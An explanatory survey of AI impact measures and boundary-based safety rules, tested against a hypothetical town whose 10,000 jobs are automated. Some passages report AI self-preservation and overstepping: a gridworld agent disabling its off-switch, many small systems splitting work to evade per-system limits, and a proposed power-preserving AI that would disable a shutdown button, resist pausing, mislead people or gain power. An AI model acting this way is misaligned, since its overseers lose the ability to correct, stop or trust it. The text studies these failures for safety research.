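A country could hand most of its work, trade and administration to AI systems without any boundary violation, but the country would change enormously. An alternative family of safety rules limits change itself. An impact measure is a formula that penalizes an AI system for how much it changes the world, or what is still possible in it. A low-impact agent is an AI system trained or built to keep this penalty small.

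*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task. A robot sent for coffee should bring the coffee and otherwise leave the world as it was. This is attractive because designers don't have to list everything the robot mustn't break, though Naiff and Goel add that low impact is hard to formalize.

Suppose a town has 10,000 jobs, and its employers jointly ask one AI system to do all of them. Every employer signs a contract, and the staff get notice and severance pay. Boundary respect allows this. A low-impact agent might refuse, in the sense that its total score is higher if it does nothing.

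### Comparing the town with a world without the AI

In one of the earliest detailed proposals, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the score

U = u − μR

where u is its score for the task, R is the penalty for its impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They cap u so that the agent can't justify a huge impact by doing the task to excess.

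To calculate R, the agent compares the future with one in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. It does this for a long list of unrelated facts, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. If X means that the AI is on and V is one possible combination of all these facts, then R is the largest value, over all combinations, of

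|P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

Suppose the list has only one fact, whether at least half of the town's adults have jobs. The probability that they do is 99% without the AI and 5% with it, so R is 0.94. If finishing the task earns 1 point and μ is 2, the agent scores 1 − 1.88 = −0.88 for automating the town and 0 for doing nothing, so it refuses. If μ is 1, it scores 0.06 for automating the town and goes ahead.

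The formula needs some changes to handle billions of facts. Any exact combination of that many facts is extremely unlikely whether or not the AI is on, so even the largest difference in probability would be tiny. Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer versions of the formula, and a usable one would probably have to compare the facts separately or in small groups.

They also propose measuring an AI's impact by how much randomly sampled evidence someone would need, decades later, to work out whether it was ever on. The more evidence needed, the lower the impact. If nobody in a town went to work any more because of the AI, a small sample would be enough, so its impact would be high.

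A low-impact agent can therefore refuse something that boundary respect allows. It refuses because the change is large, not because of what happens to the workers in particular, so it would also refuse to bring 10,000 jobs to a town that had none.

### When the town can't go back

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two choices. The baseline is the imagined course of events that the agent compares with what happens. The deviation measure is the way the difference is calculated. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation, where β plays the same role as μ.

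Their own deviation measure, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. Let reach(x; y) be 1 if the world is already in state y and 0 if there is no way to get from x to y. In between, it shrinks with every step the journey takes. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and there are N possible states, the penalty is

(1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

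where the sum covers every possible state y. Only losses count, because the formula replaces any gain with 0.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, an agent had to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route that left the box movable. An agent with a cruder penalty, based only on how hard it was to return to the exact baseline state, took the shortest route. Both routes made an exact return impossible, so the cruder penalty was the same for each.

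Suppose the town can be in only three states, in which people do all of the work, half of it or none of it. The AI could automate everything within a month. If people keep their skills, employers could rehire half of them in 12 months and all of them in 24. Each month of delay multiplies reachability by 0.99.

| State of the town | Reachability before automation | After automation, skills kept | After automation, skills lost |
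|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| People do half the work | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0 |
| People do none of the work | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | | 0.11 | 0.66 |

The penalty is six times as high when the town can't return to its earlier state. The higher penalty fits the worry about disempowerment well, since a loss of control matters most when it is permanent.

However, the formula measures what the agent itself could bring about. If the AI keeps the training manuals and could retrain everybody within two years, the old town stays reachable and the penalty stays at 0.11, even if the residents couldn't rebuild their workforce without the AI. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. An assistant can take away a person's influence over an outcome while leaving that outcome possible, and a reachability measure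 would show no change.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants in gridworlds to help one person while a second person, the bystander, pursued her own goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened later, and compared this with her influence under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant reduced her influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. These assistants mostly moved boxes, so the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in real towns. But the experiments confirm that an assistant can disempower someone just by helping someone else. For example, a scheduling assistant in an office might keep booking the best meeting rooms for one manager.

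### Power that the agent gains

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes it for cases in which designers have given an agent the wrong goal and want to correct it later. The designers can't list every goal they might switch to, so they choose some auxiliary goals, even at random. An agent whose ability to pursue those goals doesn't change will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

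Let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The penalty for the action is the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of

|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

Turner and colleagues divide this sum by the total the agent could score after doing nothing, and multiply the result by a weight λ. Krakovna and colleagues' version averages over the auxiliary goals.

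The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. In one gridworld test, an agent would soon be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch. With the full penalty and the ability to plan several steps ahead, the agent left the switch alone, although this meant never reaching its goal. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on made it better at nearly everything.

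Suppose the auxiliary goals in the town are to generate electricity, make bricks and plant trees. Running every workplace would make the AI much better at all three.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable score if the AI declines | Attainable score if it runs the town | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate electricity | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Make bricks | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Plant trees | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | | 150 |

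The scaled penalty is 150/30 = 5. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent loses 3.35 points, so it refuses a task that earns it 1 point.

But this penalty comes entirely from the AI's own gain in power. Suppose instead that the AI designs 10,000 machines that obey only the employers, hands them over and keeps nothing. The workers lose just as much, but the AI can generate no more electricity than before, so its penalty is close to 0. Adding "keep the residents employed" to the auxiliary goals wouldn't fix this, because the formula would measure how well the AI could employ them. An AI that runs every workplace could hire everyone tomorrow, so its ability to achieve that goal goes up.

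*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that the options attainable utility preservation protects are the agent's own. Refusing to accumulate power is still valuable, since a single AI system in charge of a whole town would be hard to remove, but it doesn't protect the town's residents from losing their jobs to machines that someone else owns.

### Counting the effects on other people

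Some researchers have tried to put other people into the formula. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term at the end of the agent's task, when its reward becomes

α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here r is the agent's ordinary reward and s′ is the state in which it leaves the world. Each V is a guess about how well others can expect to do from that state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. γ discounts later rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

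In one gridworld, two agents needed the same key to get into a factory. A related formula, for agents that act at the same time, produced these scores:

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | Its score | The other agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

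The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the other agent 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 is enough.

A similar agent would subtract the losses of the town's workers from its own score. Suppose each of 10,000 workers can expect 100 points from life before automation and 60 afterwards, a total loss of 400,000, and the task is worth 300,000 to the agent. If the agent weights the task and the losses equally, and we ignore the discount, it refuses. If the employers also promise every worker a pension that raises the 60 to 110, it accepts. A version by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gives no credit for making people better off than they were at the start, but it wouldn't subtract anything here either, because no worker ends up worse off. Both versions would let the town become comfortable and powerless unless their estimates of people's lives include the value of having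 a say.

They also briefly describe a variant in which the agent tries to keep the world in a state where others can still use their skills. This variant would penalize the agent for the loss of the last bakery even if the bakers had good pensions, so it comes closer to protecting people's influence.

These formulas leave hard practical problems unsolved. Nobody has a realistic set of guesses about what everyone in a town wants, and one person's points may not be worth the same as another's. Caring about one person can also make things worse for another. In another example, an agent that gives a garden's owner ten times the usual weight builds a fence around the garden, so a third agent has to take a longer path. Protecting the town's workers from automation would likewise raise prices for their customers.

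A comparison of four versions of the town shows how much depends on the measure:

| What happens | World without the AI | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Effects on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs everything, skills disappear and workers become poorer | Large penalty | Large | Large | Large |
| Same, but employers own and control the machines | Large | Large | Small | Large |
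| The AI runs everything but could retrain everyone, and workers become poorer | Large | Small | Large | Large |
| The AI runs everything, skills disappear and workers get generous pensions | Large | Large | Large | None |

Recent work has moved from gridworlds to agents built on language models. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether these agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when their task never mentions that harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable utility penalty by having several overseers, such as smaller models, score an agent's proposed actions against a cautious default. One overseer could score an action's effects on a town's residents, but somebody would have to decide to include that overseer.

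### A thousand small orders

Employers in a real town would be more likely to use many AI systems than one. Suppose a regulator forbids any single system from replacing more than 1% of the town's 10,000 workers. Employers then use 1,000 systems, each of which replaces ten workers, or 0.1% of the workforce. Every system stays at a tenth of its limit, but together they replace all 10,000 workers.

Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem with their approach and suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. That may prevent some kinds of coordination, but it doesn't help here, because each system has replaced only ten people whether or not it ignores the other 999.

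Indifference can even make a large joint effect possible, as their own asteroid example shows. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the planet changes a great deal. So they imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one, and each considers only the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would then miss for lack of the other coordinate, so supplying just one has almost no impact. Both AIs supply theirs, and the laser hits. People want this result with an asteroid, but it happens because two actions that each count as low-impact have a large effect together, which is also how the town's workplaces empty.

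A penalty proportional to the number of jobs replaced would be harder to evade than a limit. A system that replaces ten people would get a thousandth of the penalty for the whole town, but also a thousandth of the reward, so splitting the order would gain nothing. But many impact measures aren't proportional. In the example with a single fact, replacing ten people hardly changes the probability that half of the town's adults have jobs.

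Suppose the town can rebuild its workforce as long as at least 3,000 people still work, because they can train the rest. If relative reachability counts only whether a state can be reached, and not how long that takes, the first 700 systems incur no penalty for irreversibility, because the town can still rebuild. The 701st would leave only 2,990 workers, so it faces the whole penalty and may refuse to take the jobs. Its refusal would be a real but fragile safeguard. If ten people then retire and nobody replaces them, the town can no longer rebuild anyway, and the remaining systems can take the other jobs without any further penalty of this kind.

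The regulator could instead set one limit for all AI systems together. At 1%, the 1,000 systems could replace 100 people in total, or a tenth of a job each. Somebody would have to keep a register, decide who gets a share and punish cheats. This could work, but it would be a law about the town's economy rather than a property that engineers can build into one agent. Research was slow to take up such cases. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observed that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent, and it described settings with several agents as a direction for future research.

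### When a rival would take the order

Suppose there is one large order again, but a rival company's AI would accept it tomorrow if this one declined. If this AI had never been switched on, the rival would have automated the town a day later. If the change lasts 20 years, this AI is responsible for one day out of about 7,300, so its measured impact is about 1/7,300 of what it would be without the rival.

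Even a chance that the rival would step in reduces the expected penalty. If the rival would take the order with probability p, the expected penalty is roughly (1 − p) times the full one, so a 90% chance removes about nine-tenths of it.

The measurement is correct, since refusing would delay the town's automation by only one day. But the rival can reason in the same way. If each AI expects the other to accept, each finds that accepting changes almost nothing, and both are willing to accept. If each expects the other to refuse, each would face the full penalty for accepting, so both refuse. The same two agents could therefore automate the town or leave it alone, depending on what they expect of each other.

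Attainable utility preservation works better in this case. If the rival took the order, the rival would control the workplaces, so accepting still gives this AI much power it would otherwise lack, and the AI refuses no matter what the rival does. A rival with the same penalty would refuse too, but the employers could then turn to a thousand smaller systems or to a company that doesn't use impact measures.

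Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a related difficulty. If their AI failed to start, its builders would probably switch it on again, so the imagined world without the AI would be much like the world with it. They suggest having the agent ignore those later attempts. Designers could likewise have an agent ignore its rivals and compare the town with one in which no AI system takes the order.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem when two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Each can point out that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway, but courts have generally held both responsible. An impact measure built on that principle would attribute the full effect to every AI system that accepts the order. But a person who doesn't start a fire usually has no competitor waiting to start one for money. If only one company adopts the stricter measure,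 it loses the order and delays the automation by a day. The measure protects the town only if nearly every supplier adopts it.

### What counts as doing nothing

The order may not need a particular rival if automation is already under way everywhere. An impact measure then depends heavily on its baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual baseline as a scenario in which the agent takes no action, but there are several ways to define that scenario.

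Suppose other companies would automate 90% of the town's jobs over the next ten years whatever this AI does, and the AI automates all of them now.

| Baseline | What the AI compares the town with | Share of the lost jobs that counts against it after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The town on the day the AI arrived | 100% |
| Inaction | The town if the AI had never done anything | 10% |
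| Stepwise inaction | The town if the AI skipped only its next action | About 10%, spread over many actions |

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to stop changes that other people make, even though it seems the obvious way to protect the town. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. In the town, such an agent might try to keep young people from moving away or a shopkeeper from retiring. It could easily violate boundaries to keep things as they were.

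The inaction baseline removes that incentive but can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as impact. For the same reason, an AI that a town pays to save its hospital might let the hospital close after the payment arrives.

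Stepwise inaction avoids both problems in these tests because the agent compares each action only with skipping that action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses it for an agent meant to behave altruistically. But each completed step becomes part of the next baseline. If the AI automates ten jobs a week under a limit on each action, it can automate all the town's jobs in 1,000 weeks without exceeding the limit, just as the 1,000 separate systems did.

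Krakovna and colleagues illustrate another weakness of stepwise inaction with an AI driving along a winding road. If the AI did nothing for a moment, the car would crash. Spilling coffee over the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so the AI isn't penalized for it. Similarly, if a town's only large employer is about to go bankrupt, the town's jobs would disappear anyway, so an AI system could take them all with little penalty.

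The problem is more serious in Leventov's scenario, where AI stops maintaining systems that people can no longer run themselves. Under stepwise inaction, doing nothing always has a penalty of 0, so an AI that stops pumping a town's water is not penalized. If the measure counts all changes, including improvements, the AI is penalized for pumping the water, since that makes a large difference to the town. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world where nobody ever switched the AI on. It handles this case better, because people in that world would probably still know how to run the pumps, but only if the agent can work out what decades without it would have been like.

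### The cost of a strict limit

Much stricter limits would also block changes that nearly everybody wants. Suppose 600,000 people die each year in a country, and an AI system discovers a cancer cure that would save 30,000 of them. Deaths would fall by 5%, so a rule against changing any important statistic by more than 1% would forbid the cure. The same rule would forbid designing a power plant that halves the price of electricity. Both inventions would also put some people out of work, for example in cancer wards or coal mines.

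Measures that count only losses penalize a cure less, because a cure mostly opens up new possibilities, but it can still close some. If it wipes out a disease and nobody keeps a sample, every state of the world that contains the disease becomes unreachable, and relative reachability gives all states equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would keep the cure from being penalized, but it requires working out what people value, which impact measures were supposed to avoid.

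Allowing desirable change can also conflict with keeping AI systems under control. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains as well as losses toward the penalty can stop an agent from disabling its off-switch, but also makes it harder for the agent to improve anything. The weight on the penalty, λ, is just as hard to choose. In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the agent's run and its ability to pursue anything else, so agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal.

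Lowering the weight μ until the agent does something useful may not be safe either. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI could do nothing through a million reductions of μ, then behave dangerously after the next one. In some cases there may be no safe setting. People would report and discuss almost anything a powerful AI did, and this could influence economic policy or later AI research. An AI able to foresee those effects would have to do nothing or accept a large impact.

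Their remedy is to exempt the results that people want. For instance, people might ask an AI for stock market advice and agree to announce in a year if it has made them rich. The AI would then compare the world with one in which they got equally rich through random tips, so their wealth wouldn't count as impact but any other large change would. A health ministry could similarly exempt a cure for cancer.

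The town's employers could also exempt the automation of its jobs, since that is the result they are paying for. Krakovna and colleagues designed their penalty to allow effects that a task requires. They compare a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. The reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase shouldn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Because the employers set the reward, they can treat the jobs like the eggs, even if the workers see them as closer to the vase.

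### Critch's proposal to measure impact by boundaries

Critch has suggested a way to permit the cure without exempting every good result by hand. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, he treats an impact penalty as a way for an AI system to recognize when its work is "too much". He proposes that "too much" will often mean violating the boundary of a living system or of something that supports life. His examples are encroaching on a person's privacy or freedom, moving a company's money without permission, and destroying a beautiful park to build a road.

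Counting only boundary violations as impact removes most of the drawbacks of a strict limit. A cure that patients choose to take violates nobody's boundary, however many lives it saves, and neither does cheap electricity that reaches people through a lower bill. An AI system could therefore change the world enormously and stay within the limit, as long as people consent to the changes.

But the same reasoning permits automating the town, whether one system or a thousand carry it out. The employers let the AI in and the workers learned of it by letter, so no boundary was crossed. Impact measures gave a different result from boundary respect in this case because they counted changes that cross no boundary. If "too much" means a boundary violation, the two rules give the same result, and neither forbids the automation.

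Critch's wording leaves some room for a stricter reading, since he writes "often" rather than "always". A town's economy could count as something that supports life, and he gives a park a boundary even though it isn't a person. But a bulldozer physically enters the park, while the AI enters the economy through contracts that its members sign. If those contracts violated the economy's boundary, then hiring a plumber who charges less would violate it too.

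Critch's account of when an AI system has done "enough" comes closer to what the workers have lost. "Enough" often means enough to keep a living system going, such as enough food for a person or enough money for a business, and these are parts of a niche. But Critch's proposal uses them to decide when an AI system can stop working on a task, and doesn't require the system to leave anybody with enough.

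## Rules that forbid disempowerment without forbidding change

A better rule would let AI systems cure cancer and cut the price of electricity but stop them from taking control away from people. Several existing ideas might provide such a rule, and the most comfortable version of the automated town is a good test of them. In that version, AI systems do all 10,000 jobs, every resident draws a generous pension and nobody has violated a boundary, but the residents can no longer run the town or change how it works.

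### Humanity as one living system

If humanity has a boundary of its own, as Critch's account suggests, a rule against violating it could forbid disempowerment even when each person's boundary stays intact.

The simplest way to draw humanity's boundary adds nothing to the boundaries around individual people. It defines humanity's interior, actions and perceptions as those of everyone combined. If each person's next thoughts and actions depend only on her own interior, actions and perceptions, apart from luck, then the same holds for all people taken together. Humanity's infiltration is therefore 0 whenever each person's is 0, and it doesn't rise when workers lose their jobs to cheaper machines.

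A wider boundary could also enclose what people share, such as laws, roads and power stations. Something could then cross humanity's boundary without crossing any individual's. But whether a crossing occurs would depend on whether an AI system that runs a government's power grid counts as part of humanity. If it does, its decisions are humanity's own, however little any person has to do with them. If it doesn't, it crosses the boundary every time it opens a switch, and only the government's consent prevents this from being a violation.

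So somebody has to be able to agree on humanity's behalf. If humanity's decision process is everything that people buy, sign and vote for, humanity has already consented to the automated town. If the process is a vote in a world assembly, the result depends on the voting rules. In the United Nations General Assembly, for example, each country has one vote, so a two-thirds majority of countries can represent less than a tenth of the world's people. A rule that everyone has to agree would let any one person block a change.

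Critch's condition that a living system must keep itself going as a decision-maker does apply to the comfortable town. A humanity that no longer decided anything important would fail the condition even if everyone were healthy. A rule that AI systems must preserve humanity's decision-making would therefore forbid disempowerment, but it mostly restates the goal. An engineer would still need a way to tell whether humanity was deciding for itself.

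### Protecting niches

Since a living system also needs a niche, designers could forbid AI systems from destroying niches as well as violating boundaries. Taken literally, this rule would guarantee every job and business. The translator could stop her competitors from cutting their prices, and no city could have replaced its gas lamps. A workable rule would have to protect people while letting their jobs and businesses fail. An AI service could then take all the translator's customers as long as she still had food, a home and some means of support.

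This version would help in Leventov's scenario because it would oblige AI systems to keep supplying power and water until people could manage without them, whether or not the systems had promised to.

American law already protects some animals in this way. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids people to harm them, and in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995) the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that counted destroying their habitat as harm if it killed or injured them. A logging company could therefore break the law by cutting down trees that owls needed, even if it never touched an owl. The challengers included families who depended on the timber industry and said the regulation had hurt them economically. AI systems with a similar rule would often have to choose whose niche to protect, as the government did between the owls and these families, and somebody would have to tell them how to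 choose.

The comfortable town still satisfies this rule, because its residents have food, homes and the freedom to make plans. An environment, such as a well-run zoo, can be hospitable in Critch's sense without giving its inhabitants a say in how it develops. One could add influence to the list of human needs, but then the rule would require a way to measure influence, and the rest of the niche would no longer matter much.

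### Counting people as players

Dalrymple's most ambitious aim for boundaries is a rule against excluding humans from cooperation, which addresses influence more directly. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who distinguishes concern for people's welfare, respect for their autonomy and cooperation with them. A society could protect people's welfare and respect their autonomy while still excluding them from everything important.

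In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin asks how boundaries could help with this. Dalrymple suggests that an AI system could use them to find the humans in the world and then treat them as players in a cooperative game. The system would have to treat people as players even if it could predict them so well that they seemed more like computer-controlled characters in a video game. He adds that he hasn't thought much about this direction.

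A cooperative game is a mathematical model that specifies what each possible group of players could achieve without the others. Dalrymple doesn't say how the players should divide the gains. A common answer is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what she adds, over every order in which the players could join. With two players, that is the average of what she could achieve alone and what she adds when the other is already there. Here is what it gives people in three situations, if we treat them as one player and AI systems as the other:

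| Situation | People alone | AI alone | Together | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems need people | 20 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| AI systems can manage without people | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| AI systems may act only if people agree | 20 | 0 | 120 | 70 |

In the middle row, people are full players and get exactly what they could have produced by themselves. If AI systems alone could produce 10,000, people would still get 20, or about 0.2% of the total. Their share is small because they have little to add, as was true of the workers, even though no one has excluded them.

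In the last row, by contrast, AI systems may do nothing without people's agreement, so people keep a large share however productive AI becomes. The production web, whose companies end up trading only with each other, would violate such a rule. But a veto gives people much more power than a say in decisions, and people would have to decide who holds it. If every resident of the town has a veto, nobody can open a bakery without the other bakers' consent, while if only the employers have one, the town automates as before.

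### Nozick's limit on taking resources

Libertarian philosophers have long defended rights that resemble boundaries, and they had to ask how anyone could come to own land that was once open to all. John Locke allowed people to claim it if they left "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick adopted a weaker condition, known as the Lockean proviso, which says that taking something out of common use must not leave others worse off than if they could still use it freely.

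In Nozick's example, nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies if someone honestly buys up every water hole, or if all the others dry up through no fault of his. Owners also may not combine their property in ways that break the proviso. This is valuable because the rule can forbid a harmful result even when every step towards it was innocent. If AI-run firms bought all the farmland and left people to starve, they would violate the proviso even if every seller had been willing.

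However, Nozick explicitly leaves out losses from competition. Someone who takes unowned materials, makes the same product as another seller and wins her customers hasn't worsened her position in the sense that counts. He also thinks that a medical researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms deprives nobody, since the drug wouldn't exist without him. On this view, the translator has no complaint, and neither do workers who lose their jobs to a new machine.

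The comfortable town easily satisfies the proviso, because Nozick compares people's lives with what they would be if nobody owned anything. He thought a free market would hardly ever violate the proviso except in a catastrophe, because productive societies are so much richer than that. If people in a world without private property could live on the equivalent of $3 a day, firms that owned the whole world could satisfy the proviso by giving everyone $4 a day.

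The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this comparison leaves out who gives the orders. A man who used to farm common land may earn more as the new owner's employee, but he now has to do what the owner says. A stricter proviso could use today's living standards as its baseline, or even today's shares of land and energy. The living-standards baseline would still allow people to be comfortable but have no control. Using shares would better protect people's economic power, but it would also preserve the present distribution of wealth, in which many people own nothing.

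### The kind master

The philosopher William D'Alessandro has urged supporters of boundary-based ethics to read the libertarian literature and the work on republicanism, a theory of freedom with roots in ancient Rome.

Philip Pettit gives the best-known modern version in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with her choices at will, even if they never do. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master happens to let him.

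A rule against domination captures what is wrong with the comfortable town better than the other rules do. An AI system that runs everything and never violates a boundary is like the kind master, and whoever can retrain it could become an unkind one. The rule would forbid building such a system unless the residents could overrule or replace it. It would still permit a great deal of change. The translation service ruins the translator's business, but it can't tell her what to do, and Pettit doesn't regard ordinary buying and selling as domination.

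Pettit counts even some refusals to act as interference. He thinks a pharmacist interferes with a customer by refusing, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. A company that could cut off a town's only water supply whenever it liked would have the same sort of power, whatever notice its contract required.

But Pettit insists that only an agent, such as a person, a company or an organized group, can dominate people, and that a mere system or network can't. Suppose 1,000 separate AI-run firms each do a thousandth of the town's work, and the residents could replace any one of them tomorrow. No firm has much power over the residents, yet the residents have lost as much control as if one firm did everything. Critch designed the production web story, which has the same structure, to show that control can disappear without anyone taking it.

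A check can also be unusable in practice. Residents with the right to switch off the AI systems are unlikely to do so if it would leave them without water. A government could require that people be able to run the water supply, the power grid and the hospitals for, say, 90 days without AI. An inspector could test this, and the rule would apply however many suppliers there are. Voters would have to pay every year to maintain skills they hoped never to need.

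### Why respectable rules can still be unsafe

All these repairs rely on the assumption that an AI system with a good enough rule will behave safely, which D'Alessandro (2024) doubts in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Deontology is the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, including boundary respect. Many deontologists hold that causing harm is much worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. The philosopher David Benatar and others have used similar premises to argue against having children. A new person will suffer as well as enjoy things, so if harm counts for much more than benefit, it may be wrong to create her.

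An AI system that reasoned in this way wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone. Most deontologists think a prohibition limits what you may do yourself and doesn't license you to stop others by force. D'Alessandro mentions a milder possibility, a bargain in which the AI helps people live longer if they agree to a moratorium on births. If people accepted freely, there would be no next generation, even though nobody's boundary had been violated.

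Designers might respond by adding absolute prohibitions, such as "never kill people". But as D'Alessandro explains, almost every action has some tiny chance of causing a death, so a system that avoided all risk could do almost nothing. If designers instead permit risks below some threshold, the rule gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. A system forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction should choose the thousand deaths, but the rule forbids both equally.

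Thresholds are especially weak against gradual changes. Suppose a rule lets an AI system do anything that has less than a 1% chance of permanently reducing people's control over their society. The system takes 200 independent steps, each with a 0.5% chance. The rule permits every step, but the chance that at least one permanently reduces people's control is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

### Making human power the goal

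Another approach measures people's power and makes AI systems look after it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that considers a wide range of goals a person might have, without trying to work out which ones she actually has. For each goal, it estimates the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. It then squares these probabilities and adds them up, which gives roughly the number of goals she can reliably achieve.

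Squaring the probabilities gives a higher score to someone who can reliably get the outcome they choose. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, scores 4 × 0.5² = 1.

The system combines people's scores by dividing 1 by each score and adding the results, and it tries to keep this total low, both now and later. This gives the most protection to the people with the least power. If Ana's score falls from 2 to 1, she loses her last real choice and the total rises by a half. If Ben also started with 2, even unlimited power for him would lower the total by no more than a half, so nothing he gains can make up for her loss.

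But two people in Ben's position could together outweigh Ana. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from a list of axioms and calculate how strong the protection is. Its strength depends on an adjustable number, ξ, which is 1 in the example. Ana's last choice is safe from the combined gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 people in Ben's position. To protect her against eight billion, ξ would have to be about 33, and the system would then give almost no weight to anyone except the very weakest.

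Suppose that each of the town's 10,000 workers has a score of 60, and that 100 owners have 100 each. The total is about 168. If automation cuts the workers' scores to 20 and makes the owners almost all-powerful, the total rises to 500, so the system prefers to leave the town alone. If pensions raise the workers' scores to 80 instead, the total falls to 125 and the system prefers to automate. The system therefore allows the comfortable town if the private options that pensions buy raise the residents' scores by more than losing control of the town lowers them.

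It may not lower them at all. Suppose the residents used to vote on whether to keep their school open, and that the result was a toss-up whatever any one of them did. After automation, an AI system decides, and it will certainly close the school. For this decision alone, the scores are:

| Who decides | One resident | All residents as a group |
|---|---|---|
| The residents, by a vote | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
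| An AI system that will close the school | 0² + 1² = 1 | 0² + 1² = 1 |

Each resident's measured power doubles when she loses her vote, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result and certainty raises the score. The measured power of the residents as a group falls by half, which fits the worry about disempowerment much better. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could measure the power of groups too. But 20 people can form more than a million groups, and someone would have to decide which of them count. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that they haven't studied people's ability to influence one another's power, which is much of politics.

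The formula also doesn't account for dependence, because it counts whatever people can achieve with the AI's help. People who relied on the AI for everything would still score very high if it gave them whatever they asked for. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people.

This could be surprisingly effective. Suppose a person has a score of 1,000 while the AI works and 1 if it fails after people have lost their skills. Training people to keep their skills lowers the first score to 950 but raises the second to 100. In a simple one-period version of the formula, the training is worthwhile if the chance of failure is more than about 1 in 19,000. An AI system that assumed a higher chance than that would have its own reason to keep engineers who could run the grid without it.

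Other predicted behaviour is less welcome. The system would generally let people pause it, unless it estimated that they depended on it too much. It would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because pressing the button would end its help for good. It might mislead people about each other if false beliefs helped them to cooperate, and it might gain power faster than they did. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether these behaviours are faults, since the system would adopt them only when doing so increased people's measured power. For Pettit, a system that decides whether people may switch it off dominates them, however well it uses that power.

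The experimental evidence is slight. In a gridworld, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way without knowing where she wanted to go. It did so in all five training runs, but the gridworld contained only one person.

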